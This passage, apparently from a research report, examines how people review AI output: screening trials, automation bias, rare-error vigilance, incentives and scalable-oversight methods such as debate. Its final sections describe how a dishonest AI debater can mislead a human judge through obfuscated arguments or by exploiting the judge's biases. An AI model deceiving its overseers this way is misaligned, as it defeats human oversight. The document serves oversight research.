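| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists with the AI found 29% more cancers per woman screened and did 44% fewer readings, while recalling almost the same number of healthy women. The trial ruled out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers, which was its main aim. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, so earlier treatment could well help these women.

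This is the strongest evidence in this field that people and AI can divide work well, although other trials have found smaller gains. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, found that programmes in which AI sorts the cases detected about as many cancers as usual and recalled 11% fewer women. Many of them had set their thresholds to keep detection steady.

### Why MASAI doesn't show that readers catch the AI's misses

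MASAI compared two complete arrangements, so gains on other cancers could hide losses among those that the AI scored too low.

The design may even have encouraged such losses. Lång and colleagues wanted to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected radiologists to recall fewer women with low scores, which would prevent false alarms, and more women with high scores. A radiologist who responds as intended will also be less likely to recall a woman whose cancer the AI has wrongly given a low score.

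Lång and colleagues argue that the AI did not seem to cause harmful automation bias, because the false-positive rate did not rise. That is reasonable evidence about commission errors. Radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women with scores in the top 1%, so they were willing to overrule the AI's alarms. But the false-positive rate does not include cancers that radiologists miss because of a low AI score.

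The six cancers found among women with scores of 1 to 7 don't settle the question either, because we don't know how many visible cancers those women had. The radiologists would have found half of them if there were 12, but only a sixth if there were 36. Even missing 30 cancers would be hard to see in a trial where the AI group's total was 76 higher.

A direct test requires radiologists to read the same kind of case without AI. Lång told Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, that the team is running the AI on the comparison group's mammograms. This will show how radiologists working without AI did on examinations that the AI scores low. The team is also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible at screening.

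Readers and AI also tend to miss the same cancers. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this AI gave its top score to 87–90% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45% of interval cancers. Part of the reason is that some interval cancers aren't visible on the screening images. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the screening images for 46 interval cancers and judged 19 to be truly negative. An AI system marked the right place in 16 of the 46 and the wrong place in 11. An organisation that assumes human and AI mistakes are unrelated will underestimate its escape rate.

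### Keeping the AI's opinion separate

Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, hid the AI's results from radiologists while they read. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that an examination with a high AI score went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected it. Hiding the results keeps the AI from influencing the first readings, but someone has to settle the extra disagreements. When the AI replaced one of the two radiologists, the programme detected 4% more cancers than usual, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The number of cases needing arbitration rose by 38%, according to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*.

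The *Human–AI interaction* study shows that a good catch rate does not guarantee a good result. It compared cases where an AI gave the first opinion with cases where a radiologist did. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that the second reader would reach the right decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Yet final accuracy was lower with the AI first (80.8%, compared with 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers chose. In MASAI, by contrast, the overall result was good, but nobody yet knows how well the reviewers caught the AI's misses.

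### What a highlighted region can explain

Many AI products highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the answer, in the hope that reviewers will notice when the AI has relied on something irrelevant.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a 2023 experiment published in *JAMA*. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and estimated how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were. They judged two cases without AI to set a baseline, and later cases came with predictions from either a standard model or a deliberately biased one. One biased version gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. *The Hospitalist* reports that 226 clinicians saw the predictions with highlighted images and 231 saw them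 without.

Clinicians' baseline accuracy was around 73%, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The table shows changes from that baseline in percentage points. Healthcare Dive also reports the two gains.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and highlighted image |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

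The highlighting recovered about two of the 11 points that clinicians lost when they used the biased model, a difference that could be due to chance. Jabbour said clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to tell them. That is hard for someone who has never seen how the model normally behaves.

A highlight can also be in the right place when the answer is wrong. Suppose an X-ray shows a shadow at the base of the right lung, caused by fluid from heart failure. The AI highlights the shadow and reports pneumonia. The doctor looks there, sees a real abnormality and takes it as confirmation. The highlight shows where the AI found its evidence, but not why it reported pneumonia rather than heart failure. A blood test for heart failure would help the doctor more, because its result doesn't depend on the AI.

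Highlights also don't always represent the model faithfully. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes an Alzheimer's study in which researchers applied LIME to three models that classified brain scans, each with over 82% accuracy. LIME is a common technique that explains a complex model's answer by fitting a simpler model that behaves similarly in that case. The highlighted regions partly overlapped, but each model also had regions that the others didn't. Clinicians who saw only one model's highlights might have thought those regions were the important ones.

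In some other experiments, explanations added little to advice from an accurate AI. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 participants received AI advice with either the model's performance figures, the features that had influenced its answer, or similar examples. Average sensitivity was between 0.60 and 0.62 for all three.

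Explanations may still help people accept correct advice. Hildt describes a Danish trial in which software listened to emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests. The software recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, but dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more than dispatchers who received none. Hildt suggests that they ignored the alerts partly because no explanation came with them, though the many false alerts could also be to blame and nobody has tested the reasons. Even if Hildt is right, an explanation that persuades dispatchers to believe correct alerts may not help them notice wrong ones. If it only supports the AI's answer, it could make wrong alerts more convincing too. This is one reason researchers have tried debate, in which a second AI system argues for the opposing answer.

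### Scores and wording

A confidence score helps a reviewer decide where to spend time if they know what the number means. In MASAI, a score in the top 1% was at least 9.8 out of 10, which a reviewer could easily mistake for near-certainty of cancer. Among the first 39,996 women, 490 examinations scored that high, and radiologists found cancer in 136 of them (28%). The message "28 in 100 women with this score have cancer" would be harder to misread.

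Even an accurate confidence percentage describes a group of cases, so a reviewer can't use it to tell whether a particular answer is right. If 99% of the answers that an AI labels "99% sure" are right, a reviewer who skips them all will miss the 1% that are wrong. In Rainey's X-ray study, every AI diagnosis came with a confidence percentage, and the students still appeared to do worse when the diagnosis was wrong.

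The wording of a message matters too. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) replaced the marks on the mammogram with a short message beside it. Each of 152 participants judged 300 images, 30 of which contained a cancer. The software gave an alert for 20 of the cancers and for 90 of the 270 healthy images.

| Participants | Message with an alert | Message without an alert |
|---|---|---|
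| 39 | "Cancer Present" | None |
| 39 | "Cancer Likely" | None |
| 38 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| 36 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

People relied too heavily on the messages even without salient marks, so such marks cannot be the only cause of over-reliance. They missed fewer cancers when the wording was definite and the message appeared only as an alert. Patterson and Kunar had predicted that an explicit "absent" message would make people search less than no message would. The "normal" tag in the German screening programme is such a message, so a programme could test whether its radiologists find more cancers without the tag.

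The result for definite wording is harder to apply. "Cancer Present" was true for only 20 of the 110 images on which it appeared. The participants worked for about half an hour for course credit, but radiologists who saw that message every day would soon learn that it was usually wrong and might start to ignore it.

It seems safer to be open about the software's limits. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Patterson and Kunar report that people searched more thoroughly when told that the CAD system was less accurate. Instructions can also direct attention to what the AI has left unmarked. Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, gave online workers a similar T-and-L puzzle with simulated AI marks. Workers told to take most care with the images that had no T caught more of the Ts that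 the AI had missed. Warnings about false alarms had relatively little effect, probably because a wrong mark is easy to check, while finding an unmarked T requires searching the whole image.

### A worked choice for one clinic

Suppose a clinic takes 1,000 chest X-rays a month, and 20 of them show lung cancer. Its AI system marks 16 of those 20 and 80 healthy ones. The figures below are invented, but they follow the general pattern of the experiments.

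| Design | Marked cancers found (of 16) | Unmarked cancers found (of 4) | Total found | X-rays a person reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist without AI | 12 | 3 | 15 | 1,000 |
| Marks shown from the start | 15 | 1 | 16 | 1,000 |
| First answer recorded, then marks | 14 | 3 | 17 | 1,000, with a second look at 96 |
| Radiologist reads only marked X-rays | 15 | 0 | 15 | 96 |

By reading only the marked X-rays, the radiologist finds as many cancers as before with less than a tenth of the work. But each month, four patients with cancer get a normal result that no person has checked. If the clinic chooses this design because it lacks staff, it should not tell patients or regulators that a radiologist reviews every X-ray.

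When the radiologist sees the AI's marks from the start, they find one more cancer than without AI but overlook two that they would have found alone. The AI left those two tumours unmarked, and the radiologist searched those images less thoroughly as a result.

Recording a first answer gives the best total here, so a clinic with enough radiologists should probably start with it. The radiologist still dismisses two marked cancers after first deciding that the X-ray was normal. A colleague who has seen neither opinion could read every marked X-ray that the radiologist wants to clear, adding at most 82 readings a month.

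The design also depends on a careful first search. If the radiologist hurries because the AI will check the image anyway, and finds only one of the four unmarked cancers, the total falls to 15 and the advantage over working without AI disappears. The clinic can check for this by comparing the accuracy of the radiologist's first answers with their accuracy before the clinic introduced the AI.

The clinic could set the display to mark the suspicious area, leave out any "normal" message and show the patient's previous X-ray beside the new one. The older image lets the radiologist check whether a marked shadow is new. This comparison won't help if the patient has never had an X-ray, or if the tumour was already there last time and everyone took it for a scar.

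## Keeping checks going when errors are rare

The radiologist in that clinic looks through 1,000 X-rays a month to find 20 cancers. Breast screening in North America finds even fewer, about three or four per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Reviewing a good AI system's output is similar because nearly all of it is right. As the system improves, errors become rarer, and the reviewer is likely to catch a smaller share of them. This is partly because attention slips, but even a fully attentive reviewer would have less to gain from checking.

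### Why people miss rare things

In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues gave people an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). Later studies also found this low-prevalence effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

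People seem to miss rare targets because they want stronger evidence before they say "yes", rather than because they see them less well. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a task with few targets (1% to 30% of trials) with one where about half the trials had a target. With few targets, people's threshold for saying "yes" was about 1.8 standard deviations higher, a very large effect. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals showed much the same shift as novices.

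The direction of the shift is hardly in doubt, but its true size may be smaller than 1.8. Shifts were bigger in small studies than in large ones, which can happen when weak results go unpublished, and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria.

Raising the threshold for objecting is partly a sensible response to rare errors. A reviewer with the same ability as those in Wixted's example (a d′ of 2) could object readily, catching 84% of errors and rejecting 16% of correct outputs, or reluctantly, catching 50% of errors and rejecting 2.3% of correct outputs. The table compares the results for 10,000 outputs.

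| Wrong outputs | Reviewer objects | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Readily | 4,200 | 800 |
| 5,000 | Reluctantly | 2,500 | 115 |
| 100 | Readily | 84 | 1,584 |
| 100 | Reluctantly | 50 | 228 |

When half the outputs are wrong, a reviewer who objects readily catches 1,700 more errors than a reluctant one and wastes 685 more correct outputs. When 1% are wrong, the readier reviewer catches only 34 more errors and wastes 1,356 more correct outputs. Most people would become more reluctant to object when errors are this rare, but they may become too reluctant. If a wrongly rejected output wastes ten minutes and a missed error loses ten hours, objecting readily still saves 340 hours and wastes 226.

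Telling people after every trial whether they had been right raised their threshold by about one further standard deviation. Caruso and colleagues suggest this is because nearly all of the feedback confirms that "nothing there" was correct. Summaries after each block of trials made no clear difference, but only six comparisons tested them, all from one publication. A review tool that congratulates people each time they correctly accept an output could therefore make them worse at catching errors.

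When real targets become rare, people who sort items into categories without feedback can start counting more things as targets. A reviewer who seldom sees a false statement might start flagging sentences that are merely awkward.

Reviewers may miss rare errors because their minds wander, as well as because their threshold for reporting an error has risen. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured how often 60 people's minds wandered during search and concluded, in the words of their title, that "low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering". Someone who answers "nothing there" without looking has fewer catches and fewer false alarms, so inattention can look partly like a higher threshold in the statistics. An organisation would treat the two differently, since breaks might help a reviewer whose mind wanders but do little for one who has decided that errors are too rare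 to bother about.

### Adding errors for reviewers to find

Wolfe's team tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including forcing them to respond more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials with many targets and telling people after each of these trials whether they had been right. This also raised false alarms.

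Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered the extra targets among the real trials instead. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls. Each block had 250 real trials, 10% of which contained a T. In one block, half the students also got 50 probe trials, which always contained a T. After each probe trial, a red circle showed where the T was. These students found more of the real Ts in that block, and false alarms stayed rare. Bursts of the kind Wolfe's team used worked about as well.

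The benefit depended on what the probes contained. In a later experiment the target could be a T or an O, and one of these letters appeared in 80% of the probes.

| Target | Found without probes | Found with probes |
|---|---|---|
| Letter in 80% of probes | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| Letter in 20% of probes | 66.9% | 69.9% |

The three-point gain for the less common letter could be chance. In another experiment, students whose probes contained only one of the letters got no better at finding the other. Eye-tracking suggests that this is because the probes mostly changed where students looked first. Students looked at about 17 of the 24 items before deciding that there was no target, with or without probes, but with probes they started with the items that resembled the common letter. In the other experiments, students with probes took slightly longer to give up, so they may also have searched a little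 more.

An organisation that plants known errors to measure its reviewers' catch rate could get some of this benefit at the same time. But if a law firm plants only invented citations, its lawyers may get better at noticing those but not omitted precedents. It may also take many planted errors. Becker's students saw two probes for every real target. To raise the error rate that reviewers see from 1% to 10%, a firm would have to add 100 wrong drafts to every 1,000 real ones and make sure none of them reached a client.

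Many countries require airports to do something similar. Threat Image Projection software adds a fake weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and tells the screener straight away if they spot it. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system, but the performance data are classified, so outsiders can't see which settings work. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

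### Appealing to reviewers' motives

Kunar and colleagues tried cheaper methods in five experiments, mostly on people with no medical training who looked for cancers in 500 mammograms. Twenty of the mammograms contained a cancer. In a separate letter task, people looked for a T, which was equally rare.

| What participants received | Task | Missed targets | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| False report that they missed more cancers than most people | Mammograms | Fewer | More |
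| False report that they missed fewer | Mammograms | No clear change | No clear change |
| False report of too many misses and too many false alarms | Mammograms | No clear change | More |
| A pledge to sign, promising to do their best | Letters | Fewer | No clear change |
| The same pledge | Mammograms | No clear change | No clear change |
| A passage on why finding cancers matters | Mammograms | Fewer | No clear change |

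The false criticism reduced misses the most, by about 1.6 standard deviations, but it did so by making people more willing to say "cancer", without making them better at recognising it. It would also stop working once reviewers learned it was false. The passage about the medical stakes reduced misses by about 0.9 standard deviations. An organisation could use something like it honestly and at almost no cost, but professional radiologists already know why cancers matter, and nobody knows whether the effect would last for months. Each condition had only 20 people, so even the clearer results need repeating.

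After the experiment with criticism and praise, participants rated their own effort. Those the researchers had criticised rated theirs lowest but missed the fewest cancers, so here too the reviewers' own accounts were a poor guide to how well they had checked.

Rewards can help too. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people detected rare targets better when rewards were unequal, but how often a target appeared influenced them more than the reward did.

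### From images to text

All the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled used visual search. Someone looking for a T among Ls knows the shape, has everything on one screen, and usually decides within a few seconds. A doctor checking a discharge letter spends minutes on it, doesn't know what the error looks like, and may have to open another document to see it. The jump from 7% to 30% therefore can't be used to estimate how many errors reviewers will miss in text.

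The tendency to stop early probably carries over. A lawyer who has looked up 40 citations and found that all the cases are real has a reason to skip the next one. A raised threshold for flagging errors should matter less when checking citations, because a case either exists or it doesn't. It should matter more when a reviewer judges whether a summary is misleading, because they can decide that a doubtful sentence is close enough.

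Feedback is also scarcer in text review. A lawyer may never learn that an accepted paragraph was wrong, or may learn months later from the other side. Based on evidence from visual search, this should make the shift smaller. In one face-matching study that Caruso and colleagues describe, people missed more of the rare mismatches only if they received feedback.

### How long a check is worth making

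*Counting the Bandages* contains a model in which the reviewer never gets bored or distracted and still checks less as the AI improves. It treats checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/k)

where k is the mean time it takes to find one. With k at 5 minutes, the reviewer finds 63% of errors in 5 minutes, 86% in 10 and 95% in 15, so each extra minute achieves less than the one before.

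Suppose it takes 10 minutes to repair an error, and an error that escapes costs someone 600 minutes later. Catching it then saves 590 minutes. If q is the share of drafts that are wrong, one more minute of checking saves about

q × (590 ÷ 5) × e^(−V/5)

minutes, and the reviewer should stop when this falls to 1. At the start, when V is 0, the saving is 118 × q. Checking therefore pays only if q is above 1/118, or about 0.85%. Above that rate, the best length of check is

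V = 5 × ln(q ÷ 0.0085)

The reviewer stops when the share of drafts that still contain an undetected error has fallen to 0.85%, whatever it was at the start.

| Error rate | Best length of check | Catch rate | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 72% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

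Cutting the AI's error rate from 30% to 1% saves 17 minutes a draft, but about as many errors reach the client because the reviewer's catch rate falls from 97% to 15%. This happens even though the reviewer makes the best possible decision every time. A drop in an organisation's catch rate after it upgrades its AI system therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its reviewers have become careless.

Making errors quicker to find reduces escapes. If links to the sources cut k from 5 minutes to 2, the escape rate falls to 0.34%, and the best check at a 10% error rate takes about 7 minutes instead of 12.

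Misjudging the error rate does real harm. Suppose the AI gets 10% of drafts wrong but the reviewer believes it gets 1% wrong. They check each draft for 50 seconds, and 8.5% of drafts go out with an error, ten times as many as should. The reviewer appears to save about 12 minutes a draft, but the missed errors turn this into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. Overestimating the error rate tenfold would lose only about 7 minutes, so it is safer to be too suspicious. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also models how workers' mistaken beliefs about an AI system affect their effort, and therefore whether a better system improves the joint result.

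Reviewers can't easily learn such low rates from experience. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, someone would have to check 352 drafts thoroughly and find no errors.

The paper tested some of these predictions on the AI reviewer that checked company figures. Each draft had nine lines, with an error in at most one. The reviewer's instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. When given the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but it nearly always looked up either none of the lines or all nine. In another test, the instructions said 3% of drafts had errors when 30% did. The reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per draft than when it had the true rate, and wrong figures got through in 22.5% of drafts instead of none. Adding a warning to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. These results come from one AI model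 following the time values in its instructions, so they don't show that people would behave the same way.

### Where the search model breaks down

The model assumes that a draft contains at most one error that matters, that repairs introduce no new errors, and that the reviewer decides in advance how long to check and keeps to it. If the reviewer instead stops at the first error they find, the escape rate is no longer constant, but it changes only modestly, from 0.77% at an error rate of 10% to 0.60% at 30%.

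The exponential formula matters more, because it implies that a reviewer who looked for long enough would find every error. But some errors leave no evidence, such as a missed allergy that nobody recorded in the notes. If 3 in 10 errors are like this and the AI is wrong 10% of the time, at least 3% of outputs will contain an error that the reviewer misses, however long they spend. With other search curves, the best length of check no longer follows the logarithm of the error rate. Whatever the curve, though, underestimating the error rate never leads to a longer check or fewer missed errors.

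The least realistic assumption is probably that the reviewer counts all the harm from an escaped error, since a client or a patient usually bears most of it. Suppose the reviewer would suffer only 60 of the 600 minutes of trouble. Checking is then worthwhile for them only at error rates above 5 ÷ (60 − 10), or 10%. A reviewer acting in their own interest would skip a check that should have lasted 12 minutes.

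### Paying people to stay vigilant

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, study how an employer could use pay to correct this. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's publication, describes their "human-AI contracting paradox," in which motivating people to look for AI errors costs more as those errors become rarer.

Suppose an employer can't see a reviewer's effort and pays a bonus for each output that turns out to be right. A careful check catches 90% of errors, and the reviewer wants at least $10 to do one. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises the chance of a correct output by 9 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $10 ÷ 0.09, or $111. The minimum rises to $1,111 at a 1% error rate and $11,111 at 0.1%. The employer would pay this bonus on almost every output, including those nobody checked, because nearly all of them are right anyway.

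Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that no payment rule based only on accuracy avoids the problem. Random spot checks of ordinary work don't help, because they seldom land on an AI error. However, for complicated payment rules, they prove only that pay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1 ÷ the error rate. Growth at that rate would be much slower than the tenfold jumps in the example, so a clever scheme might be affordable in practice.

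Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers for catching planted errors. If the employer plants an error in one output in 20, a careful check of one output has a 4.5% chance of catching a planted error. A bonus of $222 per catch then makes checking worthwhile, and it costs the employer about $10 per output however accurate the AI becomes. Reviewers must not be able to spot the planted errors without checking, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real mistakes that the AI has made.

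Yin and colleagues tested the scheme only with simulated workers, for whom more effort meant catching more errors, both natural and planted. Becker's students got better at finding only the kinds of target that the probes contained. If reviewers do the same, the employer will be paying them to watch for only the kinds of error it thought to plant. This is another reason to prefer planting the AI's past mistakes, as long as the current version still makes similar ones.

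The paradox also depends on what the reviewer has to lose. The proof assumes that pay can never fall below zero. But a lawyer can lose a licence or a reputation, which may be worth far more than any bonus, and the court suspended Leslie without her employer having to pay a bonus. Still, the threatened loss, like the bonus, has to grow as errors become rarer, and there is a limit to what anyone can lose. Some employers can also see part of the effort, such as whether a reviewer opened the source, and could reward that directly. However, a reviewer might open a source without reading it properly, just as Bainbridge's operators could copy down numbers without taking them in.

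According to Knowledge at Wharton, a company facing these costs may delay adopting better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. In the search model, where the reviewer takes every cost into account, choosing a less reliable system is never worthwhile. That choice can make sense only when the employer has to pay for the reviewer's effort.

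A better option is to choose a system with predictable weaknesses. Suppose an AI gets 1% of contracts wrong, and all the errors fall in one type that makes up 5% of the work, so the error rate within that type is 20%. In the search model, the reviewer should spend about 16 minutes on each contract of that type and none on the rest. That averages 0.8 minutes across all contracts, the same as when the errors are spread evenly, but the escape rate falls from 0.85% to 0.04%. The test described earlier, in which reviewers mark the cases where they expect errors, shows whether an organisation can do this.

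### Losing the skill to check

Even well-paid and attentive reviewers need to know how to do the work. The best-known evidence that AI can erode this knowledge is the Polish colonoscopy study that Sánchez describes. After their centres introduced AI, doctors working without it found growths in about a fifth fewer procedures than before.

That is a large fall in three months, perhaps too fast for doctors to have forgotten what a growth looks like. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to point growths out. A few days of unaided work might reverse that habit, whereas a lost skill would take retraining. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so it can't separate these explanations or rule out other changes at the centres. It also measured how the doctors worked without AI, not whether they caught its mistakes. But a doctor who misses more growths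 alone would presumably also miss more of those the AI leaves unmarked.

*The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a model, which it credits to Singh and others, of how much unaided work people need to keep their skill. They learn from cases they work through themselves, but only when the AI would have failed, and they forget a little with each case they leave to it. To stay at the same level, the share of cases they must work themselves is

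forgetting rate ÷ (forgetting rate + learning rate × AI failure rate)

If the learning rate is five times the forgetting rate, people must handle 67% of cases themselves when the AI fails 10% of the time, and 95% when it fails 1% of the time. For radiology, the paper puts the share above 90%.

These high shares depend on the assumption that people learn nothing from a case the AI got right. The paper notes that even if people learn something from actively checking a correct output, the required share still rises as the AI improves, unless they learn as much from such a check as from working through a failure. But the rise can be tiny. If they learn half as much, the shares in this example become 27% and 28%. How much practice reviewers need therefore depends mainly on how much they learn from active checking, which a hospital would have to measure.

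*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, describes a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them and may become worse at recognizing a strategic omission. The piece offers no data on lawyers, but the harm could plausibly show up in omissions, because noticing a missing clause requires reviewers to know what they would have included themselves. Someone who no longer drafts contracts can still compare a quotation with its source.

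The article recommends regular practice without the AI, much as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. In medicine, this could deprive some patients of a second opinion that would have helped them. Radiologists can avoid this by recording their own answer before they see the AI's marks, so that every image provides practice and every patient still gets the AI's opinion. A law firm that did the same with every contract would lose most of the time the AI saves, so it would have to choose some contracts for its lawyers to draft from scratch and then compare with the AI's versions.

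## Helping reviewers judge work they could not do themselves

Some reviewers never had the knowledge their task requires, unlike a lawyer who has stopped drafting contracts and can relearn the skill. A hospital manager can read an AI system's analysis of a drug interaction carefully several times and still miss a mistake, because they can't tell a wrong mechanism from a right one. Breaks and bonuses don't solve this. The manager needs evidence that they can understand and that would look different if the analysis were wrong.

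Research on this problem is called scalable oversight, a name that comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei and others published in 2016. They were mainly concerned that people don't have time to check every action an AI system takes while it learns. Later researchers also asked how people can judge work they would get wrong even with plenty of time.

To test a method, researchers need to know the right answers. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, in which a person without expertise tries to judge the work of an AI system that knows more than they do, and an expert who knows more than both settles who was right. Most of the experiments below work roughly like this, so they can't show directly what would happen on questions that no expert can settle.

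### Debate and consultancy

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, which may be wrong. They often assign that answer at random, so it is wrong about half the time. In open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it favours, which is closer to how people use AI at work.

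*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reproduces several debates between two copies of GPT-4o, each of which could cite sources. One debate was about the true claim that most patients who recover from COVID-19 make antibodies. The judge, a member of the public, first called the claim false, with a confidence of 61 out of 100.

In the first round, Debater A argued that the claim was true and cited a newspaper report that nearly everyone who caught the virus developed antibodies. Debater B argued that it was false and cited a study in which some patients had no detectable antibodies. B also mentioned that 94% of patients in that study had higher antibody levels than uninfected people. The judge asked A whether antibodies could last for decades, as A had suggested.

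In the second round, A used the 94% figure against B, since it meant that most patients do make antibodies. B switched to how long antibodies last and cited a study in which levels halved every 73 days. The judge asked A for more evidence that antibodies can last.

In the third round, A cited research on immune memory and pointed out that the claim was only about whether antibodies develop. B warned that COVID-19 can trigger antibodies that attack the body's own tissues. The judge decided the claim was true, with a confidence of 85.

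The judge could see that 94% is most patients without knowing any immunology, and A could point this out because B was defending a false claim and had little evidence for it. But the judge's questions were about a side issue. The judge also explained the verdict partly by saying it makes sense that recovering patients would make antibodies, so the claim's plausibility may have mattered as much as the arguments.

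Another of these debates misled its judge. The claim was that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure to the virus, which the dataset labels false. The judge started with the right answer at a confidence of 53 and ended with the wrong one at 78. The debater on the wrong side cited a study in which 43% of male blood donors and 29% of female donors had antibody-rich plasma. Its opponent replied that men's levels fall faster, which conceded that they may start higher, and the judge took this as an admission. The opponent never questioned the 43% itself, for example by asking whether the men had been more seriously ill. (The claim is also vague enough that someone could dispute the label.)

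### Why a lie might be harder to defend than to expose

Irving, Christiano and Amodei base their case for debate on the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The judge has to check only the point on which the debaters disagree, not the whole argument.

Suppose an AI system presents a calculation with 1,024 steps and a wrong result. Its opponent says which half contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds a single step is left, and the judge checks it. The system has to defend a false claim in every round, while its opponent only has to identify that claim. A judge who can check one step can therefore settle an argument far too long to read.

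Debate helps a judge catch a mistake only if the opposing debater can find it. The obfuscated-arguments problem arises when a debater gives a long argument that contains a flaw neither side can locate. If an argument has 100 independent steps that each look 99% certain, and the conclusion needs all of them, the chance that they are all right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The opponent may have good reason to think the conclusion is wrong without knowing which step fails. If only one step is wrong and the opponent challenges one at random, the judge will find nothing wrong with it 99 times out of 100.

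The judge can't solve this problem by rejecting every long argument that someone calls flawed, because a dishonest opponent could then defeat a sound long argument by calling it flawed.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 as a reply. One AI system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, assigns each a probability. The prover then challenges one of these estimates as too high or too low, and the two repeat the process on that smaller claim until they reach a claim the judge can check. The estimator never has to locate the flaw. In the example, it can assign 99% to every step, which leaves the conclusion at 37%, and a prover that can't locate the flaw can't show which estimate is wrong.

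An honest prover is guaranteed to win only if it has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the estimates change slightly. If the estimator lowers the probability of each step from 100% to 99%, the probability of the conclusion falls to 97% for a three-step argument but to 37% for a 100-step argument, even if every step is sound. Some true claims may have no stable argument, and the prover could lose when defending them. The theory also assumes that the judge is reliable on the small questions at the end and that training gets both systems to play well.

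Human judges may not be very reliable. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work showing that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting a judge's systematic mistakes. For example, if a judge always trusts the side with more statistics, a debater can learn to supply statistics.

### A critic instead of a debate

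A simpler kind of help is an AI-written critique, which lists the problems in a piece of work. William Saunders and colleagues tested this on summaries in 2022, and Nat McAleese and colleagues tested it on AI-written code in 2024. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) says that such critiques helped people find flaws, but that critics could also report problems that did not exist. Saunders's team found that larger models wrote better critiques but also produced work that was harder to criticise, so it isn't obvious that reviewers gain as models improve.

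When a critic objects to a problem that doesn't exist, it does little harm if the reviewer can check the objection. Suppose a critic reads 200 legal memos, 20 of which are wrong. It objects to 16 of the wrong ones and 36 of the sound ones, so about 31% of its objections are justified. A reviewer who can check each objection will catch the 16 wrong memos. One who can't follow the objections has to accept them all and reject 36 sound memos, ignore them all, or judge them by how convincing they sound.

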